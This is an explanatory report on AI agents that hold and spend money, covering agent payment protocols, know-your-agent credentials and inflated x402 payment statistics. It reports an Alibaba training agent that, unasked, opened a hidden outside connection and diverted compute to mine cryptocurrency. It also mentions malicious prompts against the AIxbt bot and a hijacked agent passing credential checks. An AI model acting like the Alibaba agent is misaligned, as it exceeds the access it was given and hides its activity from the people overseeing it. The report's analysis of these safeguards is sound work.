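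Stablecoin holders remain partly pseudonymous, because investigators can follow the money but may not learn whose it is until it reaches an exchange. An observer also can't tell an agent from a human. This is less distinctive than Marino and Juels suggest, because banks have the same trouble when an agent uses a customer's login, although a bank can phone the customer.

Automaticity is the most speculative of the three. A contract can release a payment automatically only if it can verify that the job is done. This is feasible for some digital work, but for events in the physical world the contract needs an oracle, a service that feeds it outside information. The assassination bounty therefore requires a reliable source to report the death and a killer who trusts that source. The honest seller of computing power is a much more plausible accomplice, and the agent could pay that seller with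 a plain transfer.

"Categorically new" seems too strong, because human criminals have had access to all four properties for years. But an agent with its own keys can receive, keep and spend money without anyone's prior approval, and that would matter a great deal for an agent with no accountable owner.

### Four cases

None of the four incidents that Marino and Juels cite clearly shows an agent holding money beyond human reach. In one, though, an agent gave away a large sum that nobody had told it to send.

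Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. In 2024, traders responded to its posts by creating GOAT, a memecoin (a token whose value rests mostly on jokes and speculation). The bot's share of GOAT rose to more than a million dollars, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. This made Truth Terminal famous as an AI millionaire, but humans created its wallet, as the analytics firm Arkham (2024) noted. Andy Ayrey, the bot's creator, wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar body (ChainCatcher, *Truth Terminal Founder*).

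Coinlive reported that Ayrey later said he had set up a foundation to hold the wallets as of early 2025, which he described as a form of guardianship until Truth Terminal could become independent. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey also sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, in a private sale. The money seems to have stayed under human control throughout.

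AIxbt, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about $100,000 worth of ether in March 2025. Marino and Juels describe this as an attack that fed the agent malicious commands. But according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer said that the attacker had got into the dashboard that controls the bot, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". In the same article, the maintainer also blames malicious prompts, so it is unclear how far the attacker had to fool the AI. The team responded by moving its keys, which suggests it had held them all along. A thief took the money from its owners, so it would be a stretch to call this an AI escaping human control.

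The best evidence for Marino and Juels's argument is an agent called Lobstar Wilde. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it a wallet holding $50,000 of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. In February 2026, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent meant to send about $300 of LOBSTAR but sent all the LOBSTAR it had, worth about $441,000 on paper, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

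Pash traced the mistake to a crash. When he restarted the agent, it still had its notes and personality but no longer remembered that it owned the tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.

The agent could sign transfers without approval, though Pash had set up the wallet and could presumably access the keys too. A limit on the size of each transfer might have prevented the loss, but it would have needed a reliable price for a token that was only days old. The recipient sold the tokens for about 40,000 dollars, so the headline figure overstates the value of what the agent gave away. Marino and Juels wrongly say that the intended gift was 100 dollars and that the price of SOL jumped by 32 percent. It was LOBSTAR's price that jumped, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally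 sent 53M LOBSTAR*.

Afterwards, the agent paid people about $500 worth of tokens for tasks such as writing poems and visiting landmarks, and trading fees reportedly brought its wallet back above $300,000.

**The Alibaba case** came to light when the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers where researchers were training an agent to write and run code. They first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts matched the times when the agent was running code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own account, reports that the agent had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. No one has described a wallet being involved.

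Marino and Juels write that the agent opened the connection to mine, but the team reports the connection and the mining as separate findings. The team doesn't say whether the mining earned anything or who held the keys to the address that would have received any coins. But computing power that Alibaba was paying for was clearly outside human control until the researchers noticed.

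## How agent payment protocols work and whom they identify

An agent with its own wallet can send stablecoins to any address, but it still has to find out what a seller charges, where to send the money and how to prove it has paid. Agent payment protocols standardise these steps. The main ones appeared in 2025 and early 2026. x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol let software pay for things on the web, while the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Visa and Mastercard let an agent use somebody's card.

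None of these protocols checks the payer's identity documents. If anyone knows who the payer is, it is usually the firm that supplied the wallet or card used for the payment.

### A three-cent query over x402

Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. Engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed the payment protocol x402, which put the code to use in May 2025.

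Suppose an agent with an unhosted wallet sends an ordinary web request for a freight price to a data company that charges three cents per query. Under the *x402 Specification v2*, the company's server replies with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each entry gives the network, the currency or token, the amount, the recipient and a time limit. Three cents in USDC is listed as 30,000 millionths of a dollar.

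The agent signs an authorisation instead of sending the money itself. The authorisation has six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the start time, the expiry time, and a random number that prevents anyone from reusing the authorisation. None of the fields is for a name. The agent then repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.

The data company can pass the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks an agent's signed payment and submits it to the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator performs two operations:

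- **Verify:** It checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window, and compares the authorisation with what the seller asked for. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
- **Settle:** It sends the authorisation to the USDC contract, which moves the three cents.

The server then returns the freight price with a reference number for the payment.

The facilitator normally pays the network fee, so the agent can spend USDC without holding ether. The facilitator can't redirect the payment, because the agent's signature covers the recipient and the amount. It also never holds the money, as Cloudflare points out.

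After the purchase, the data company knows a wallet address and whatever the web request revealed, such as the internet address of the agent's server. The blockchain shows even less. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised USDC transfer, because the request and reply take place elsewhere. An investigator who sees the three-cent transfer can't tell from the blockchain alone that it was a purchase.

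As with any stablecoin transfer, the agent can't reverse the payment if the price turns out to be wrong.

### Who can refuse the three cents

The specification's verification steps check that the payment will work but don't check whether it is lawful. Some facilitators add their own checks; Coinbase's, for example, screens payments and declines those that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Sellers need a Coinbase access key to use the service and pay a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first thousand each month. Buyers don't need a Coinbase account.

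This kind of screening relies on an address's known connections, so it can catch an agent that pays from a wallet already linked to a theft. Wallet providers can also screen on the payer's side. Privy, which supplies wallet software, explains in *Block x402 payments to sanctioned addresses* how an app can stop a payment before the wallet signs it. Privy warns that a list of blocked addresses won't catch newly created ones or indirect links to criminals.

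Coinbase says that sellers can also verify and settle payments themselves, but that using a facilitator is easier and more reliable. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), three facilitators process most of x402's volume. If those firms refused a payer, the payer would lose access to many sellers, but could still pay any seller willing to settle the payment alone. Even then, USDC's issuer could freeze the payer's address.

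The same protocol can also carry a payment from someone whose identity is known. The *x402 protocol reference* from Fireblocks, a firm that safeguards crypto for companies, describes an agent that signs x402 authorisations from wallets held there. If the payment for the freight query came from such a wallet, Fireblocks would know its customer and could refuse to sign. The data company would still receive only a signed authorisation and an address, so it might not notice any difference.

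The x402 specification lets sellers who want to know more about a buyer combine payment with a sign-in system, for example to give verified users a discount. Its example, Sign-In with Ethereum, proves only that the buyer controls an address. To get a legal name, the seller would have to register its customers or accept a credential from a know-your-agent scheme such as KYAPay. The specification also suggests labels for the US and European bank transfer networks, and anyone paying through those networks would normally be a bank's customer.

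Whether the payer is identified depends on the wallet and the seller's policy. x402 works either way, and a seller who charges three cents per query has little reason to turn away customers who won't give their names.

### AP2 and the chain of mandates

The more an agent spends at once, the more it matters whether its principal agreed to the purchase. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 to deal with this problem. According to AP2, existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, and an agent that pays by itself breaks that assumption.

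AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy and within what limits. In the 2025 version, an Intent Mandate recorded the user's request and a Cart Mandate covered the final purchase, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, separates permission to buy from permission to pay, so the shop checks a Checkout Mandate and the firms that handle the money check a Payment Mandate.

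Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy an electric kettle for at most $40, then goes to bed. The purchase would go as follows.

1. The assistant drafts two "open" mandates, which set out the limits but don't yet name a particular order. They include the assistant's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The user approves the mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface. This is a screen that runs on ordinary, predictable code and not on a language model, so the assistant can't give the approval itself.
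3. The assistant finds a kettle for 40 dollars, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for exactly that order and attaches the open ones.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks that the payment falls within the user's limits. If it does, the provider releases the payment details.
6. The shop checks that the order hasn't changed and that it also falls within the limits, then takes the payment.

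The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts whether they accept or reject the purchase. A user who is available to review the finished order can sign the closed mandates directly and doesn't need open ones.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so every other party has to check signatures rather than trust the agent. However, AP2 relies on the agent itself to follow one rule. It must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, since otherwise it might buy the same item from several shops. The shops can't see each other's orders, but the credential provider sees all the payments, so it is probably in the best position to catch a duplicate purchase. More generally, a valid mandate does not prove that nobody manipulated the agent, a problem that *SoK* classes as misuse under valid authorisation.

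A mandate doesn't necessarily identify the user either. The user can sign it, but so can an agent provider on a list that the verifier trusts. AP2 also allows one firm to play several roles and works with any means of payment. If the user pays by card, the issuing bank knows who the cardholder is, but if the payment comes from an unhosted wallet, the mandate might prove only that the holder of one key instructed the holder of another.

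Mandates are most useful after something goes wrong. Together with the receipts, they show what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. AP2 lets others decide how to settle the dispute. Whether the user gets the money back depends mainly on how the agent paid.

### Paying for the kettle with a card token

A card token is a substitute card number that works only in certain circumstances. Card networks already use tokens for phone payments so shops don't see the real number. Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa's agent services extend tokens to payments made by AI agents.

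When an AI assistant buys a kettle for a user, the purchase relies on an identity check the bank made earlier, when it verified the user and issued a card. The user adds this card to the assistant's service, and the bank confirms that the person adding it is the cardholder, for example with a fingerprint or a one-time code. The card network then creates a token for the assistant's service, usually with limits on how the service may use it.

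At checkout, the assistant's service gives the shop the token and a one-time code. The shop's payment processor sends them to the card network, which finds the real card and asks the bank to approve 40 dollars. The bank can refuse if the cardholder has no money left or the purchase looks fraudulent. The shop gets the name and address for delivering the kettle but doesn't need the cardholder's bank records or real card number.

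Many shops try to block automated visitors, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps them tell a customer's assistant from a program that copies their prices. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to the shop, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's public key to identify the agent's operator. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise a returning customer, but the bank identifies the person who pays.

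The assistant's service, the shop, its payment processor, the card network and the bank can each stop the 40-dollar payment. The payment is also reversible. The shop can refund it, and if the shop refuses, the cardholder can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop.

It is less clear who should win such a dispute. A cardholder doesn't authorise a thief's payment, but a user who told an assistant to buy a kettle and received a teapot did authorise some purchase. Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's platform, the model's developer or the shop should be responsible for such mistakes. It adds that the deadlines and evidence rules for chargebacks were written for people, who shop much more slowly than software.

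Cards cost too much for very small payments. Harvey's May 2026 report *Who Pays the Agent?*, which the crypto firm Keyrock produced with Coinbase and Tempo, puts the fixed fee on a card payment at roughly 30 cents. That is less than 1 percent of the kettle's price but ten times the price of the freight query. *SoK* adds that a card network has to authorise each payment separately, which slows down an agent that makes many of them.

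Unlike a wallet, a card token only lets the agent spend a cardholder's money. An agent that has earned a thousand dollars in stablecoins can't load them onto a card token by itself, because someone who has passed a card provider's checks must supply the card.

### Checkout inside a chatbot, and payments between machines

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a chatbot. The chatbot collects the buyer's details and sends them to the shop with a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop decides whether to accept the order, charges the token through its payment processor and handles any returns. The buyer is about as identifiable as in an ordinary online card purchase, because the shop gets a name and a delivery address and the bank knows the cardholder.

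Stripe also launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026 with Tempo, which runs a payments blockchain. As in x402, the server requests payment with code 402, but the agent can pay by card, with stablecoins or over Lightning, a network for small bitcoin payments. In an MPP "session", the agent authorises a spending limit in advance and then makes many small payments without recording each one on the blockchain, according to the data company Dune.

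With MPP, whether the payer is identified can depend on the payment method. Two agents could receive the same payment request from a server and buy the same document, one with a card that a bank issued to a named person and the other with stablecoins from an unhosted wallet.

| Protocol | Who is identified | By whom | What reaches the seller | Who can refuse | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
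| x402 | Nobody, unless the wallet provider or seller requires it | The wallet provider or seller, if either does | A wallet address and the details of the web request | The seller, any wallet provider or facilitator involved, and the token's issuer | No, but the seller can send a refund |
| AP2 | Usually the account holder or cardholder | The bank or other provider of the payment method | A signed Checkout Mandate, plus delivery details if needed | The user, credential provider, payment network, seller and seller's processor | Depends on the payment method |
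| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol, with a card | The agent's operator and the cardholder | Visa and the cardholder's bank | The agent's signature, a card token and sometimes customer details | The seller, its processor, Visa and the bank | Yes, by refund or chargeback |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's operator and the cardholder | Mastercard and the cardholder's bank | A card token and delivery details | The seller, its processor, Mastercard and the bank | Yes, by refund or chargeback |
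| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The cardholder | The cardholder's bank | Name, contact and delivery details, and a payment token | The seller, its processor and the bank | Yes, by refund or chargeback |
| Machine Payments Protocol | The cardholder if the agent pays by card, possibly nobody if it pays in crypto | The cardholder's bank, if there is one | Depends on the payment method | The seller and the firms behind the payment method | By card, yes. In crypto, only if the seller agrees |

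### Strong customer authentication in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks and other payment providers to apply strong customer authentication when a customer pays online, unless an exemption applies. The customer must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This only confirms that the person paying is the customer the provider has already identified.

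For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and recipient, so the customer has to authenticate again if either changes. This requirement, known as dynamic linking, fits AP2 well when the user is present, because the user sees the shop and the price before approving the order.

Dynamic linking is hard to satisfy when the user is asleep at the time of purchase. At bedtime the user approved a kettle for up to 40 dollars, but nobody knew which shop would sell it or at what price. AP2's open mandate may be good evidence of what the user wanted, but it doesn't contain the exact shop and price that dynamic linking requires. The assistant could prepare the order and wait until morning for a fingerprint, which is safe but defeats much of the purpose of delegating the purchase.

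Some exemptions may help. Customers can ask their bank to add a shop to a list of trusted recipients, and banks can skip the check for some payments they judge low-risk. A customer can also authenticate once to let a particular merchant collect later payments, as with a subscription. That works for an agent that always uses the same supplier, but not for one meant to search the whole web for the best price.

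Online payments of up to 30 euros are also exempt from authentication. The exemption would cover a three-cent query, but only until the customer's payments since the last authentication pass a limit, which the provider can set at either 100 euros in total or five payments in a row. At three cents each, an agent could make more than 3,000 payments under the first limit but only five under the second, so the provider's choice would largely decide whether the agent could work unattended.

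All these duties fall on payment providers. A firm that transfers stablecoins for its customers may count as a provider, but a person or agent who signs a payment from an unhosted wallet has no provider to carry out the check. The European rules therefore slow agents down when they pay through a provider that identifies the payer, but don't affect unidentified payments from unhosted wallets.

### How much agents pay, and how much of it is real

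Harvey counts 176 million x402 payments worth 73 million dollars, 98.6 percent of them in USDC. The median payment was between one and ten cents, and 76 percent were below 30 cents. A minority of large payments raises the average to about 41 cents, based on the totals. Some accounts of the report give an average of about 31 cents, but Harvey's own summary gives only the median.

Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) compares the $73 million with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes each year. At that rate, Visa processes $73 million in under three minutes.

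Other counts differ widely. Visa's figures come from the data firm Artemis and exclude payments the firm identified as artificial or as tests. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* covers payments through known facilitators on three blockchains. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify over 280 days on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. The newest figures are in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which reports on a study the analytics firm Chainalysis published on October 14, 2026.

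| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | x402, published May 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | x402 to April 21, 2026, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| TRM Labs | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
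| FintecDaily | x402 on all blockchains, reported October 2026 | More than 165 million | More than $50 million | About 30 cents |

MPP is much smaller. According to Visa, it handled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks. Visa writes that the average payment on both protocols is a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply averages of 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP.

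The larger problem is that anyone can inflate these numbers. Ling and colleagues point out that a person can pay themselves millions of times while the facilitator covers the network fee. People may do this for publicity, since public rankings list x402 services by number of payments and the promoters of some crypto tokens cite the same numbers.

A real agent that buys data at a fixed price would be expected to make automated, identical and frequent payments, even though these would look suspicious on most markets. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reached anybody else. They grouped wallets that had the same funder or suspiciously similar addresses, then followed the money between them.

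They found that 21.2 percent of the payments on Base, making up 54 percent of the total value, were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a completely closed group of wallets. Three wallets made almost all the self-payments, 27 million of them, in a two-week burst in November 2025, and stopped within two seconds of one another.

Another 63.8 percent of payments took place within groups of linked wallets that were not completely closed. The largest such group belongs to a service called lnpay. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received about 416,000 dollars and returned 98 percent of it to the wallet that had funded the group. This cost the operator about 6,900 dollars. The fee that Coinbase's facilitator now charges would have added about 31,500 dollars.

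Payments inside a group may be genuine. A custodial firm might fund many customers' agents from one wallet, and its internal payments could reflect real work that the blockchain doesn't show. Ling and colleagues therefore call this category unsuitable as evidence of independent customers, but not fraudulent. If they dropped the groups for which they had only one kind of evidence, at least 72 percent of payments would still be either fictitious or internal.

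The remaining 15 percent of payments, worth 12.8 million dollars, went to somebody outside any identifiable group. Only about 188,000 dollars of this demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers. The real market on Base was therefore worth between about 188,000 dollars and 20.3 million dollars. The upper figure includes everything that was not provably fictitious, and it is still less than half of the headline value.

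Artemis's adjusted 15.0 million dollars falls inside the range, although it covers other blockchains and a different period. Its adjusted payment count is harder to reconcile with the study, because Artemis kept 109.6 million payments, while Ling and colleagues could place only 20.5 million outside linked groups. Artemis may have removed the large artificial payments and left in many of the tiny ones.

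The artificial activity seems to respond to price. The number of payments fell sharply on January 1, 2026, when the largest facilitator started charging a fee, though some of the biggest groups were also winding down that month. Artificial activity has continued, however. In August 2026 the data firm Bitquery counted 18.3 million payments, nearly all on Base and Polygon. On Base, one wallet had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days. On Polygon, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent circulated between a few hundred wallets and a few dozen others.

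Bitquery reports far higher dollar figures than anyone else. Its total for August alone is $2.59 billion, or $317 million without one contract that it says has nothing to do with agents. Ling and colleagues show how the choice of which transfers to count can create such a gap. Their total for Base rises from $44 million to $772 million if it includes every authorised USDC transfer, rather than only those handled by known x402 facilitators.

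The estimate of USDC's share of payments seems more reliable. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* also finds that x402 payments settle almost entirely in USDC. Ling and colleagues can't confirm this, because they count only USDC transfers. Harvey considers the dependence on one issuer, Circle, a vulnerability. It also gives Circle unusual power to block payments.

These totals don't include how many payers were identified, or how many were AI agents rather than simpler programs. According to FintecDaily's report on the Chainalysis study, 87 percent of the payments on Base were for ten cents or less, and the largest category was access to AI models, at perhaps two cents for an answer or eight cents for a piece of code. An agent with no owner would need to buy that access to keep running.

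## Know-your-agent schemes: proving who stands behind an agent

A seller who accepts an x402 payment may learn only the buyer's wallet address. Know your agent (KYA) schemes try to fill that gap. The agent gets a credential and sends it with its request, so the seller can check who stands behind the agent and what it is allowed to do.

A complete KYA credential would point to a principal whose identity somebody has verified. It would contain the agent's public key, so that a thief could not use a copy of the credential. It would also limit what the agent may do, expire after a set time, and be cancellable before then. Existing schemes tend to supply some of these parts and make others optional.

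### A KYAPay token from issue to payment

An agent often reaches a service where its user has no account or saved card. South (2025) calls this the "cold start" problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. KYAPay tries to solve the cold start problem by putting identity and payment into one signed object. The payments company Skyfire launched the scheme in June 2025 and let agents and companies fund their wallets by card, bank transfer or USDC, according to Business Wire.

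*KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) describes the format as of November 2026. Agarwal and Jones submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but the IETF has not adopted it.

The object is a JSON Web Token, a short piece of text with a digital signature, of a kind that many websites already use for logins. Agarwal and Jones give the example of a customer called Mary Jane Doe. Her token lists:

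- the issuer, which vouches for the rest
- Doe's name, email address and phone number
- the platform that runs her agent, Acme Shopping Agents
- the agent's own identifier and the internet addresses it will use
- the seller and the service for which the token is valid
- a payment of 15 dollars, at one cent per request, through a Visa card token
- an expiry time, five minutes after issue

At one cent each, 15 dollars pays for 1,500 requests. The example also caps requests at 1,600, so the money would run out first.

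A purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The issuer, or a verification firm that it uses, checks the identities of Doe and the platform.
2. When the agent wants to buy something, it asks the issuer for a token for that seller.
3. The agent sends the token with its web request.
4. The seller makes sure that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, then checks the signature with the issuer's public key.
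5. The seller checks that the token is meant for it, has not expired, and matches its price and currency.
6. The seller charges the card token. If the token provides for USDC instead, the seller collects that.

The seller can keep a copy of the public key, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer for every request. It doesn't need an account for Doe either. Skyfire's documentation, *KYA-PAY Token*, compares this to a guest checkout.

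The seller in this example needs Doe's contact details. Agarwal and Jones forbid the issuer to include such details when the seller doesn't need them or the customer hasn't agreed to share them. The seller then gets only a pseudonym for the customer, and each seller gets a different one.

The issuer must keep records linking each token to the identity check behind it, so investigators could ask the issuer who the customer was. The law that applies to the issuer determines how long it keeps these records and when it has to hand them over.

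KYAPay resembles a card payment, where the bank knows who the customer is even if the shop doesn't. It also rules out anonymous payment in USDC, because an issuer must verify a customer before creating a payment token for them.

### Stolen tokens and lost control

In KYAPay the agent's key is optional. A token without one is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Agarwal, Jones and Thumma (2026), in *Using KYAPay Tokens*, a companion draft from July, accept this risk and try to limit it by saying that each token should work at only one seller and for a short time. Sellers also have to allow for differences between clocks. With the 30-second tolerance that Agarwal and Jones recommend, a thief could use a five-minute token for up to six minutes.

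If the token contains the agent's public key, the agent must sign each request with the matching private key, so a copied token alone is useless at any seller that checks the signature. Agarwal and colleagues didn't make this compulsory because keys in secure hardware are slow to use and keys in ordinary software are easier to steal. They also worried that the extra work would discourage sellers. Even a well-protected key doesn't help if malware takes over the computer that runs the agent, because the malware can request signatures just as the agent does.

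The July draft has no standard way to cancel a token. A seller can ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, if the issuer offers that service. Otherwise, the seller has to wait for the token to expire. This is probably enough for a five-minute token, since the issuer can refuse to create another.

Lost control is harder to deal with because the token shows only that Doe had authorised the agent when the issuer created it. If a malicious web page takes over the agent a minute later, the token still passes every check. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking the customer to confirm expensive purchases again, which works only if the customer is awake and attentive.

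### Delegation, reputation and proof of a human

KYAPay starts with an issuer's identity check. A delegation credential starts with the principal's permission.

South contrasts delegation with impersonation, in which an agent uses a person's own login and the website can't tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the agent's credential lists both the user who gave permission and the agent that received it. A verifiable credential can carry that permission between organisations. It is a signed digital statement that the holder can show to anyone who trusts the signer.

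Suppose a financial adviser's agent has to collect a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login system covers all three, but the agent can carry a verifiable credential that contains the client's permission, and each firm can check the credential's signature independently.

This shows that whoever controls the signing identity gave the agent certain powers, but not necessarily who that is. If the client signs with a key nobody recognises, a bank, government or other trusted issuer still has to vouch for the key's owner.

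ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, puts more weight on an agent's history. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, an agent can register an identifier and details of its services, collect feedback, and point to claims by others who have validated its work. A customer could use this record to choose between two translation agents without knowing who runs either.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites 2026 research which found that many ERC-8004 entries were placeholders with no active agent, and that few agents had much evidence attached. An operator could also create fake customers to praise its own agent. The lnpay wallets on Base showed that bulk payments cost little, so an operator could easily fake a long list of paying customers.

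Proof-of-human (or proof-of-personhood) schemes could make that kind of fraud harder without revealing who anyone is. If a registry accepted only one review per human, an operator would need to recruit a thousand people to post a thousand reviews. But these proofs don't give an exchange a name to check against a sanctions list. They also don't show that the person authorised a payment or even knows about it. And people could rent out their proofs, as they do bank accounts.

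| Scheme | What a valid credential shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| KYAPay token | An issuer verified the principal and linked them to this agent and platform | How strict the check was, unless the issuer adds that detail, and whether the principal still controls the agent |
| Delegation credential | The holder of some identity or key gave the agent certain powers | The holder's legal name, unless a trusted issuer vouches for it |
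| ERC-8004 entry | Somebody registered this agent, and it has a certain public record | Who runs the agent, and whether the feedback is genuine |
| Proof of human | One unique person stands behind the account | Who the person is, and what they have authorised |

A law-abiding shop may accept any of these, depending on what it sells, but an exchange that has to screen its customers has little use for a credential that doesn't lead to a legal identity.

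### Five checks and three tiers

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* treats KYA as work a firm does throughout an agent's life and divides it into five checks. A single credential could supply only part of the evidence. The last column of the table compares these checks with what a KYAPay token provides.

| Check | What the firm should find out | What a KYAPay token provides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it | A verified principal, though the seller may see only a pseudonym |
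| Capability | What the agent can do, and with which model and tools | Only a name, which should reflect the agent's business purpose |
| Authority | What the agent may do, including its spending limits and approved counterparties | The seller, amount and expiry time for one purchase |
| Provenance | Which instruction, data and tool calls led to the action | At most, when and how the principal confirmed the action |
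| Recourse | Who can stop the agent, dispute what it did or repair the damage | An issuer that keeps records and can refuse further tokens |

The distinction between capability and authority is the most useful part of this framework. An agent may be able to sign a transfer of a million dollars but have permission to spend only ten dollars. A seller who checks the owner's identity still doesn't know how much the agent is allowed to spend.

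*Agent-to-Agent Finance* also recommends that firms keep checking agents after approval, because a developer can change an agent's model or tools. KYAPay would probably not detect such a change. Issuers must give the agent a new identifier if its principal or platform changes, but the token has no standard field for the model. A customer's credentials could therefore stay the same even though a very different program is spending the money.

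*SoK* is more concerned with who does the work. It proposes that:

- the deployer, who puts the agent to use, passes an identity check first, which ties the deployer's legal identity to the agent's identifier
- the infrastructure operator, whose platform runs the agents, monitors their payments and reports suspicious ones
- the agent counts only as an automated process, with no regulatory duties of its own

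The proposal rests on FATF's definition of a crypto service provider, which *SoK* argues fits the platform better than the individual agent.

This division is sensible, partly because the operator can see more than any one seller. If someone splits a large sum among fifty agents, each seller sees a small, ordinary payment, while the operator can see all fifty. The division also avoids the question of whether software can be a customer.

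The scheme assumes that an agent's deployer and operator are separate. Somebody who runs an agent on their own server and holds its keys is both, so they would have to report themselves. If a deployer dies or loses control of the agent, its identifier still leads to their real name, but they can no longer stop it.

### What regulators have adopted

Researchers proposed the five checks and the three tiers, and regulators have adopted neither. In spring 2026, *SoK* reported that no jurisdiction licensed AI agents as financial institutions. As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have recognized an agent as a customer in its own right or required firms to ask for a KYA credential.

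*Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists several EU rules for the companies around an agent. The AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation covers crypto service providers, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act covers financial firms' dependence on outside technology. A company that runs payment agents might have to follow all three, but none of them makes the agent itself a customer.

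In 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, held a non-binding consultation on how financial firms should adopt AI. It asked whether its proposed practices would work for agents.

Sellers, exchanges and banks decide how much to rely on KYA credentials. A bank that accepts one still has its own duty to identify the customer.

### Building the checks into the payment

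A seller can ignore a missing credential more easily than a payment that fails to arrive, so *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* proposes having a smart contract check each payment before the money moves. Kenneth See and Xue Wen Tan, who wrote the paper in a personal capacity, work for Singapore's central bank and its media and technology regulator.

The design has a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and a compliance agent that mediates between them. The buyer's agent signs a payment authorisation, much as in x402. The compliance agent submits it to a contract called a policy wrapper, which checks it against rules on sanctions and the source of the buyer's funds. The contract records the result on the blockchain as "pass", "fail" or "pending".

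See and Tan demonstrated two cases. In the first, the payment passed both checks and the seller received the money immediately.

In the second case, the payment was large enough to require evidence of where the money came from, so the result was "pending". The compliance agent suggested splitting the payment. The seller received one part at once, and a contract held the rest in escrow. After the buyer submitted a statement about the source of the funds, the compliance agent released the rest.

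These demonstrations show that software can follow both paths without a person stepping in. See and Tan report no measurements of speed, cost or error rates, and neither case shows the system turning away a sanctioned buyer. They also don't explain how anyone establishes the buyer's identity or who vouches for the statement about the funds. If a trusted source made a false statement, the system would presumably still release the money.

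If the threshold applies to each payment separately, a buyer could avoid questions by splitting one payment into several smaller ones, as launderers do with cash deposits. A limit on each person's total would prevent this, but the contract would need something like a KYA credential to link different wallets to the same person.

The checks also apply only to payments that go through the wrapper. If the seller publishes an ordinary wallet address, the buyer's agent can send USDC there directly. See and Tan mention token standards such as ERC-3643, which build identity and permission checks into a token's transfer rules. Such a token would be harder to spend without permission, but an agent could avoid these checks by holding a different stablecoin.

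### When a credential keeps money in

Suppose an agent without an owner has earned 5,000 dollars in stablecoins and tries to rent a server. If every cloud company and exchange required a credential from a strict issuer, the agent could still trade with other agents, but it would need a person to let it use their identity before it could buy anything outside the agent economy.

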